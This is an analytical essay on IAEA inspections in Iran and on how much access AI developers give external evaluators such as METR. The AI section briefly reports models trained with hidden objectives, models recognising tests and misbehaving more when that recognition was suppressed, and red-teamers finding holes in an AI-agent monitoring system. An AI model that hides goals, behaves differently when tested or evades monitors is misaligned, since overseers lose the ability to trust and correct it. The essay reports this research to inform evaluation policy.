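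By May 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge over Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It still had a fairly good picture of the enriched uranium. For example, inspectors had verified all the uranium enriched to 60% at the underground Fordow plant since November 2022. But they could no longer measure low-enriched uranium inside the cascades, so a small part of the agency's figure for the total stock rested on Iran's estimates.

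### Why later counts cannot fill the gap

The Karaj figure of 170 centrifuges works out at roughly 50 a month. Suppose the agency knows only that a workshop makes parts for somewhere between 30 and 70 machines a month, and sees nothing for a year. Total production is then:

between 30 × 12 = 360 and 70 × 12 = 840

When inspectors return, they count 400 new centrifuges in the declared plants. Iran must have made at least 400, but it could have made as many as the upper limit of 840 and hidden the other 440. Repeating the count would not narrow this range.

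Each further month without cameras widens the range by 40 machines. From June 2022 to June 2025, the same assumptions give between 1,080 and 2,520 machines. Broken machines make the problem worse, because a state can say that it scrapped the missing ones.

The agency had good counts of installed centrifuges. By June 2025 it had counted 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But these counts did not cover centrifuges held elsewhere. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog’s blind spots* describes how inspectors in 2024 watched lorries deliver advanced IR-6 centrifuges to Fordow. Iran had told the agency that it would install them, but the inspectors did not know where the machines had come from.

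A few hundred hidden centrifuges could matter a great deal. In early 2025, a pair of linked cascades at Fordow with up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges was producing more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month from 20% enriched uranium. If the 440 hypothetical machines were also IR-6s, Iran could build a second such pair and have some left over.

Iran would also need uranium to run hidden centrifuges. The agency would probably notice if much of the declared stock of 20% enriched uranium disappeared. Iran could start instead from uranium ore concentrate, which the agency had also stopped tracking, but it would then need a secret conversion plant and far more enrichment work. The gap in the records meant that the agency could not rule out a hidden enrichment plant by accounting for the centrifuges, but it does not show that Iran had one or could easily have run one.

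The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025), a version of the same Reuters story, says diplomats expected the agency to be asked under any new deal for a "baseline", as complete a picture of the programme as it could assemble. Iran's factory accounts and carbon fibre purchases might narrow the range, as might the recordings made before June 2022, for the months they cover. But Iran alone has controlled the accounts throughout, so the agency cannot simply trust them if it suspects undeclared production.

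### Rejecting individual inspectors

The agency may send only inspectors whom the state has accepted through a process called designation. Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, the state can object to an inspector when proposed or at any later time, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. This protects a state that suspects an inspector of spying but can't prove it or can't reveal how it knows. Without this right, the state could protect itself only by closing the plant.

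The same paragraph limits the right. If a state's repeated refusal of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, after recently rejecting another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said they included leading experts in enrichment and made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

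Iran's foreign ministry called its exclusion of IAEA inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). In a note published by the IAEA in June 2025, Iran defended withdrawing inspectors' designations as a "sovereign prerogative" under Article 9 of its safeguards agreement. It said that it had rejected only a few inspectors compared with the large number it had approved, so the rejections mattered little, and that it was ready to accept new ones.

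Iran still accepted 124 inspectors in May 2025, so the agency was not short of people, but the number of inspectors is a poor measure of this loss. An enrichment specialist who has visited the same halls for years may notice a new pipe that a newcomer would miss. A replacement with the same training can learn those halls only by visiting them.

Iran's stated complaint was about four governments, whose actions the inspectors could not control. Iran could have made a better argument from secrecy. The inspectors who best understand centrifuges could also learn the most about Iran's designs by looking at them, so a state might reasonably want fewer such people in its plants.

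A state properly uses its right to reject inspectors when it objects to a particular person and would accept someone equally capable. It is obstructing inspections when it rejects people because they are good at the job, rejects them to punish someone else, or keeps refusing their replacements. Judging by Iran's own explanation, the 2023 withdrawals were punishment, though its offer to accept new inspectors counts in its favour.

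The Board took no action at its meeting that November, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. Its members could have asked Iran to accept replacement inspectors with comparable enrichment experience by a fixed date. Iran could still have excluded anyone it distrusted, and the request would have tested whether it would admit other experts.

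## The claim that inspections help an attacker

On 18 November 2026, Iran told other IAEA members that nobody could give it a "solid guarantee" that the United States would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks. Iran argued that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn those findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. This is the strongest security objection to inspections, because the United States and Israel had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

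The objection depends on four claims: that inspectors learn something an attacker needs, that it reaches the attacker, that the attacker uses it, and that refusing access would prevent this. Iran is largely right about the first two. No public evidence supports the third, that inspection data guided the bombs. The renewed attack by the United States and Israel in 2026 counts against the fourth, because Iran was then keeping inspectors out of the sites the two countries had already bombed.

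### What an attacker would want to know

An air force that wants to bomb an enrichment plant needs to know where it is, how deep it is and which rooms matter most. Iran had declared the plants at Natanz and Fordow years before 2025, and satellites could photograph them. Inspectors could have added details about the layout and where Iran kept its uranium.

Inspectors' knowledge becomes more valuable after an attack, when military planners want to know which machines survived and whether the uranium is buried or has been moved. An inspector who enters a damaged tunnel and counts the containers is also, in effect, assessing bomb damage.

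The IAEA's last figures for Iran's uranium are for 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched up to 60%, and the agency estimated the rest. If all of this uranium was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each.

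The agency cannot say how much of this uranium remains, in what form or where. In early 2026 it believed that most of the 60% material was still intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In March, Director General Rafael Grossi said a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, Reuters reports. An inspector could establish how much there is and where it is.

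On 6 November 2026, the US military offered up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for such information about the programme's "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel", according to AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and Grossi to condemn the offer.

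The reward supports Iran's claim that inspectors could learn something an attacker does not yet know. It also gives anyone with access to the sites, including inspectors, a large incentive to sell secrets.

### How the information would travel

The United States could learn much of what inspectors found through official reports, without a leak. In November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report Iran's stock of centrifuges and the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of its uranium, and to send these reports to the UN Security Council as well. The United States sits on both bodies, so it would receive the location of the uranium if inspectors returned and Grossi did as the Board asked.

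According to Iran International, Grossi has called the claim that agency data enabled the attacks an "absurd narrative" and says the agency does not share confidential inspection information with any state. His denial covers inspectors' files, but the Board's reports are written for governments. His denial could therefore be true, and Iran could still be right that the United States would be informed.

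A report that identifies a particular tunnel would help an attacker more than one that only places uranium "at Isfahan". In February 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnel complex and said that Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and up to 60% there. The traffic was visible in commercial satellite images, but the agency's earlier work helped explain why the traffic mattered.

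### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

Iran's fear of espionage has a precedent. In April 1991, as part of the terms for ending the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. Some of the security organisations that protected President Saddam Hussein also hid Iraq's weapons and documents, so UNSCOM, with help from friendly governments, began listening to their communications. What it learned about how they hid these could also help someone find Saddam.

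In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. In March, the Washington Post reported that the United States had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and spied on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The newspaper cited American government employees and documents. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had wanted inspectors to seek information outside their task, including Saddam's whereabouts.

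There is less evidence that this information helped choose bombing targets. American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, starting on the day UNSCOM withdrew its staff. William Arkin, a military analyst, argued in the Washington Post that intelligence gained through UNSCOM had encouraged planners to attack Saddam's security organisations. American officials had admitted the undercover spying, but its influence on targeting was Arkin's conclusion.

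UNSCOM was easier to infiltrate than the IAEA is. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them, while the IAEA employs its own. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, and safeguards agreements give inspectors no power to intercept communications. Iran can also reject individual inspectors, as it did in 2023. By contrast, when Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997, the commission withdrew most of the others in protest.

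In response, the UN replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, the former IAEA chief who led it, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none in return.

These differences reduce the risk of spying but do not eliminate it. If the Washington Post was right, UNSCOM's leaders did not know what the United States had hidden in their equipment. Grossi's denials could likewise be sincere but wrong if he did not know about a spy. The affair also makes Iran's 2021 demand to examine the agency's cameras look more reasonable.

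### Iran from June 2025 to February 2026

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA, not Iran, first stopped the inspections when the attacks began, and it withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

On 2 July, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi told the Board that the law might create obligations inside Iran but could not create any for the agency.

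Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in late August. On 9 September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections elsewhere. The agency would keep giving advance notice of visits to undamaged plants. Iran would first report on the condition of the bombed plants and the nuclear material there. The two sides would also review the inspection method for each plant, and the agency said it was ready to take Iran's security concerns into account.

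The agreement partly worked. The IAEA notified Iran of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven more inspections at Isfahan. Iran at first admitted inspectors only to a research reactor in Tehran, but later let them into the other three facilities there. By mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities, but Iran had sent no report on the bombed ones. Iran said that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council.

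The Cairo agreement ended on 20 November, when the Board passed its resolution asking for detailed information on the uranium. Britain's ambassador, Corinne Kitsell, said the resolution requested only what Iran was already required to provide, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions" and declared the agreement terminated. Iran had a plausible security objection to reporting where its uranium was, but it ended the agreement in response to the vote, not to a new attack or leak.

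Some inspections continued even then. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran evidently accepted inspections where it thought the risk was tolerable.

Iran refused access to the bombed sites. In a letter of 2 February, it told the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that such safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that cooperation could not depend on eliminating "perceived threats". Less than four weeks later, the United States and Israel attacked again.

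### The 2026 war and the failed return of inspectors

The new war began on 28 February, two days after Grossi attended a round of American-Iranian talks. The agency again stopped its inspections. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran also reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, where images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

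Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June. They had not been able to visit any other declared facility since the war began, so the agency could no longer confirm what was happening even at the Tehran laboratories it had inspected the previous autumn.

In mid-June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, with 60 days for talks on the details. On 22 June, Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let inspectors into the bombed facilities, according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

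Grossi still expected inspections, and said on 24 June that they "will indeed take place," according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The same day, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that Iran would discuss access to the bombed sites and the uranium only as part of a final agreement, and after "practical steps" to lift American sanctions.

A final agreement might end the threat of attack, so waiting for one before granting access is consistent with Iran's security argument. The demand for sanctions relief doesn't fit that argument, because lifting sanctions would not make the uranium's location less useful to an attacker. Iran may sincerely fear an attack and also be using access to bargain.

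The talks produced no agreement. On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It was Iran's first such referral in 20 years. The referral had little practical effect because Russia and China voted against it and could veto any sanctions. Later that month, Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only within a diplomatic agreement.

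By November, the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It also could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it had. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

The day after Iran's statement of 18 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board meeting that Iran was "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post reports that they cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites. Grossi's view counters the claim Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, made in September that safe access is "materially impossible", but it doesn't address the fear that inspectors' findings would help the next attack. One of the four governments was still at war with Iran.

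### Whether inspection data guided the bombs

In Iran's letters to Grossi during the June 2025 attacks, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, blamed him for ignoring warnings and failing to condemn Israel, and later accused him of "illegal participation". The IAEA published the letters. In them, Iran gives few details and does not allege that any particular inspector passed on a secret.

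Eslami objected to one statement by Grossi, that a "very, very destructive force" would be needed to affect a target, and said Israel had misused such remarks. A public comment like this might help a government justify using a very large bomb, but it would provide little help with targeting.

The attackers had sources other than inspectors. Israel killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Safeguards inspectors had no reason to know where these people would be. Israel had also seized Iran's nuclear files in 2018. Iran International has reported that Iran executed a former atomic agency employee for allegedly spying for Israel, so the Iranian authorities seem to suspect insiders. But a conviction in an Iranian spying case is weak evidence of who leaked.

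The new enrichment plant at Isfahan is a more specific test of the claim, because inspectors had never visited it and did not know its exact location. Iran later said the plant had been "subjected to" attack. If so, the attackers hit a plant whose exact location they could not have learned from inspectors. But diplomats believe the plant is inside the tunnel complex, so the attackers may have hit it while aiming at something else there.

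Inspection data may still have played a part, since the attackers could have combined details from agency reports with their own intelligence and would have little reason to disclose it. Iran's claim is therefore plausible but unproven, though the attackers' other sources suggest that they did not need the inspectors' information.

### What refusal protects

Iran had kept inspectors out of Natanz for more than eight months when the new attacks damaged the site's entrance buildings. Refusing access did not make the site safe, but it could have made the attacks less effective, for example by hiding where the uranium was. Nobody outside Iran can tell how much difference it made.

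The Board could also give Iran an alternative to outright refusal. It could withdraw its request for the uranium's locations and ask Grossi to report only how much inspectors had verified. Members would still learn whether any was missing. The locations would stay in the agency's files, where the main remaining risk would be theft by a spy or a hacker.

Seals could reduce that risk further. If inspectors measured the uranium once and sealed every container, Iran could then move the containers to a secret site and bring them to an agreed place each month. Inspectors would check the seals and count the containers there without learning where they were stored. But moving highly enriched uranium through a country at war would be dangerous, and the agency would have to accept not knowing where the uranium was between checks.

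In February 2026, the agency offered some flexibility by proposing to examine the design information for the Isfahan plant at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. This would let the two sides start with documents, though it would not hide the plant's location from the agency. Iran had not agreed when the agency issued its report nine days later.

These arrangements would not satisfy a state that distrusts the agency completely. But Iran accepted the Cairo agreement three months after the first bombing, so it evidently thought then that some forms of access were safe enough.

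### Whether an attack suspends the duty to admit inspectors

Iran says its attackers are to blame for the lack of inspections. Gharibabadi argued in Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026) that nobody should bomb safeguarded plants, make inspections unsafe "and then use the consequences of that very attack as a grievance against Iran". This is a powerful complaint against the United States, which bombed the plants and then sponsored the resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. IAEA members have declared in past resolutions that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

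Iran's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, which did not attack Iran. A wronged state may generally withhold what it owes the wrongdoer, but that would not normally allow Iran to withhold what it owes the agency. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The agreement stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. Iran could leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it has not done so.

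Iran's stronger legal arguments are impossibility and necessity. Inspectors cannot enter a collapsed hall, and the agency itself withdrew them during the bombing. That can excuse a delay at a particular place, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no report on the bombed plants. Article 68 of Iran's agreement requires a report "without delay" when an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, so the agreement already provides for some of the consequences of an attack.

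A report could also be dangerous if an attacker could learn from it which uranium had survived. Iran could argue that it had to withhold the report to protect an essential interest. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, a state that pleads necessity must show that it had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger, and that its action did not seriously harm the essential interests of others. The attack of 28 February proved that the danger to Iran was real. Iran would find it much harder to show that total refusal was its only protection, given the Cairo agreement and the option of leaving locations out of Board reports.

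Safeguards have continued after earlier attacks, which also counts against an automatic suspension. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued to let the IAEA check the reactor fuel that survived. Ukraine has accepted IAEA inspections during Russia's invasion. Neither case is quite like Iran's, because Ukraine wants outsiders at its plants and Iraq went on to build a secret enrichment programme elsewhere.

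The American and Israeli attacks may explain why inspectors have not seen the bombed plants since, but not why Iran had failed to answer earlier questions about undeclared nuclear material and activities. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said in September 2026 that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, Xinhua reports. But the Board had found Iran in breach over those unanswered questions on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. The referral to the Security Council cited the investigation into the undeclared material and activities, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

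### Whether uncertainty invites attack

Keeping inspectors out may also make an attack more likely, because a hostile government that cannot find out where the uranium is may assume that Iran is secretly making a bomb.

Suppose such a government thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has taken some of its uranium to a secret weapons plant. Inspectors then count the stock. If uranium is missing, they have a 90% chance of noticing, and if nothing is missing, they always find the full amount. After a count that finds everything in place, the chance that Iran has diverted uranium is:

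(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

A government that would attack only if it put the chance above 10% would no longer have a reason to attack. Without an inspection, it would still put the chance at 20%, or higher if it took Iran's refusal as a sign of guilt.

Inspectors' count of Iran's uranium could also show a government considering an attack where to aim. Inspections make Iran safer if that government would attack only because it fears a secret bomb, but they may make Iran less safe if it wants to destroy the uranium whether or not Iran has diverted any. Iran cannot be sure which kind of government it faces, and American demands that it give up the uranium suggest that an inspection that found no diversion would not settle the dispute.

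There is only limited evidence that inspections prevent attacks. After UNSCOM left Iraq in 1998, nearly four years without inspectors made it easier for other governments to believe that Saddam had rebuilt his weapons programmes. But when inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, the United States still invaded the following March. In Iran, the agency still had a good account of the declared uranium when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had seen the highly enriched uranium three days earlier.

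Inspections are unlikely to stop a government that has already decided to attack. They may have more influence on other governments, which must decide whether to support an attack, oppose it or press for negotiations. Those governments have less intelligence of their own and must rely largely on what Iran and its enemies tell them while inspectors are absent.

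## What AI developers withhold from outside evaluators

Governments that gather little intelligence of their own need inspectors to tell them about Iran's nuclear program. The public needs external evaluators for a similar reason, because most of what it hears about AI models and their risks comes from the companies that build them, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. The developer usually decides how much the evaluator sees.

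### Levels of access

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, which sets billions of numbers called weights. Further training teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though ordinary users may see only a summary. An evaluator can ask for access to the training text, the weights, the details of the further training, or the full reasoning.

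| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The replies of the finished model | How the model behaves with its safeguards on |
| A version without safety training | Replies from a model that seldom refuses | What someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards |
| Reasoning text | The working that comes before each answer | Signs that the model has recognised a test or is planning to cheat |
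| Fine-tuning | The chance to train the model further | How easily a user could strip out the safeguards or bring out a hidden ability |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it answers | Information that affects the answer but never appears in the text |
| Weights | The model itself | The results of almost any test, without asking the developer each time |
| Training data and methods | Records of how the developer made the model | Where a behaviour came from, and whether the model had already seen the test questions |
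| Internal documents and staff | Risk reports, unpublished results and interviews | Whether public claims match what the company knows |

Black-box access, the simplest arrangement, lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's weights and internal workings. A company can grant one kind of access without another. For example, it may let an evaluator read a confidential report about a model but not run the model.

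### What a limited test can miss

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in reply to one prompt in 10,000. An evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts has only a small chance of seeing it happen:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Users who send a million similar prompts would get dangerous help about 100 times. More testing would find some of the prompts that cause this, but an evaluator with deeper access can search for them instead of waiting to come across one.

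Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with white-box access could find harmful prompts more efficiently, trace behaviour to its causes and fine-tune a model to expose abilities that ordinary tests miss. They also wanted auditors to see training methods and the developer's own test results. The models they had in mind are now far out of date, but later experiments support their argument.

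In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, failed. The experiment was small, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

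Reasoning text has become more important to evaluators because models increasingly recognise tests. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the model's reasoning sometimes identified METR as the tester, which an evaluator who saw only its answers could not have known. The same year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often.

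Access to reasoning text is no longer rare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. Other evaluations are much shallower. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

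Access to internal documents can matter as much as access to the model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. After reading additional private material, METR (2026) found the published evidence inadequate, because a staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Shallow evidence can sometimes support a conclusion, particularly when a model is clearly too weak to do the harm in question.

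The February report also shows that a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything, which is harder for readers to notice. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards from inside. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR says they discovered several new vulnerabilities. They could not have found these by chatting with OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models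 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Why developers hold things back

The oldest worry is theft of a model's weights. A thief with a copy could run the model and remove its safeguards. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems.

Evaluators can't promise perfect security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents are a good reason not to send a small nonprofit a copy of the weights, but they don't justify refusing white-box tests altogether, because evaluators can run those on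 the developer's own machines.

Trade secrets cover far more material. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says the company cannot publish commercially sensitive information about computing power and training. It proposes showing this information to evaluators, who would share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

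That arrangement addresses a developer's worry about competitors but leaves everyone else dependent on the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, objects that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Accountants can certify a company's books because they agree on the rules, but evaluators of advanced AI are still working theirs out, so outsiders need to see how they reached a conclusion.

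Anthropic says that some of what it knows could be useful to malicious actors. The results of a test on making pathogens are an obvious example. This danger is a strong reason not to publish such information, but a weak reason to withhold it from a specialist. Anthropic already uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator.

Developers also have to protect their users' privacy. OpenAI raised this objection in November 2025, after a court ordered it to give the New York Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The order was part of the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but an evaluator who wanted to read real conversations would meet the same objection. In most cases the evaluator could use aggregate statistics or invented conversations instead, although it is harder to study how people actually misuse a model that way.

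Information withheld for national security reasons may belong to the government. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has helped test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb may require classified knowledge of weapon design, so a private evaluator without clearance could hardly check them.

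The risk of theft is mainly a reason not to hand over a copy, and most of the other reasons are stronger objections to publication than to letting a trusted evaluator look privately. A developer that cites these reasons to refuse all access still has to show that no narrower arrangement would work, as a state does with its centrifuges.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the largest published test of such an arrangement so far. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. A company whose models help build their successors might produce new models faster than anyone can check them.

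The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took up the time of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage of the report quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also gave them:

- measurements from pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) and from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results
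- the computing power used in each area
- benchmark scores for internal models
- analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work
- forecasts of a future model's measurements

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR had unusually deep access to documents and data, but it neither asked for nor received permission to try the newest, unreleased models itself, which is the most basic kind of access.

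Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

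Part of that result depended on data only insiders had. Mowshowitz compares it with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times, and says someone looking only at public models could still explain the pattern as a single jump. The internal models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

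METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that without AI's help it would have risen only to:

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no bottleneck holding back progress, according to Chan and Huamani. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

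### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what was missing. The missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

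Readers can therefore see that METR found no serious bottleneck but cannot examine the analysis behind that finding. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But according to Brinsa, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

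McCandlish's reason is better than most appeals to trade secrecy, because a faster race would also be bad for people outside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. But the same redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its rivals shortly before it planned to go public. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered, or whether a narrower redaction would have been enough. For example, publishing a trend without the method might help a competitor very little and still let other researchers check METR's reasoning.

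In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but left out how close to two the company thought it might be.

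In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. To its credit, Anthropic allowed METR to publish that criticism, though it could have redacted the private figures.

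Some redactions matter less. Sato, a METR researcher, listed the group's redactions to its report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Outside review can also provide a useful check on redactions while the text stays secret. For its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons.

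The IAEA can also give its Board specific information that it is not allowed to publish, but METR has no such body above it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Congress could then judge whether the secrecy was justified, although the IAEA's experience suggests that a document is more likely to leak to the press when more officials read it.

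### Government institutes

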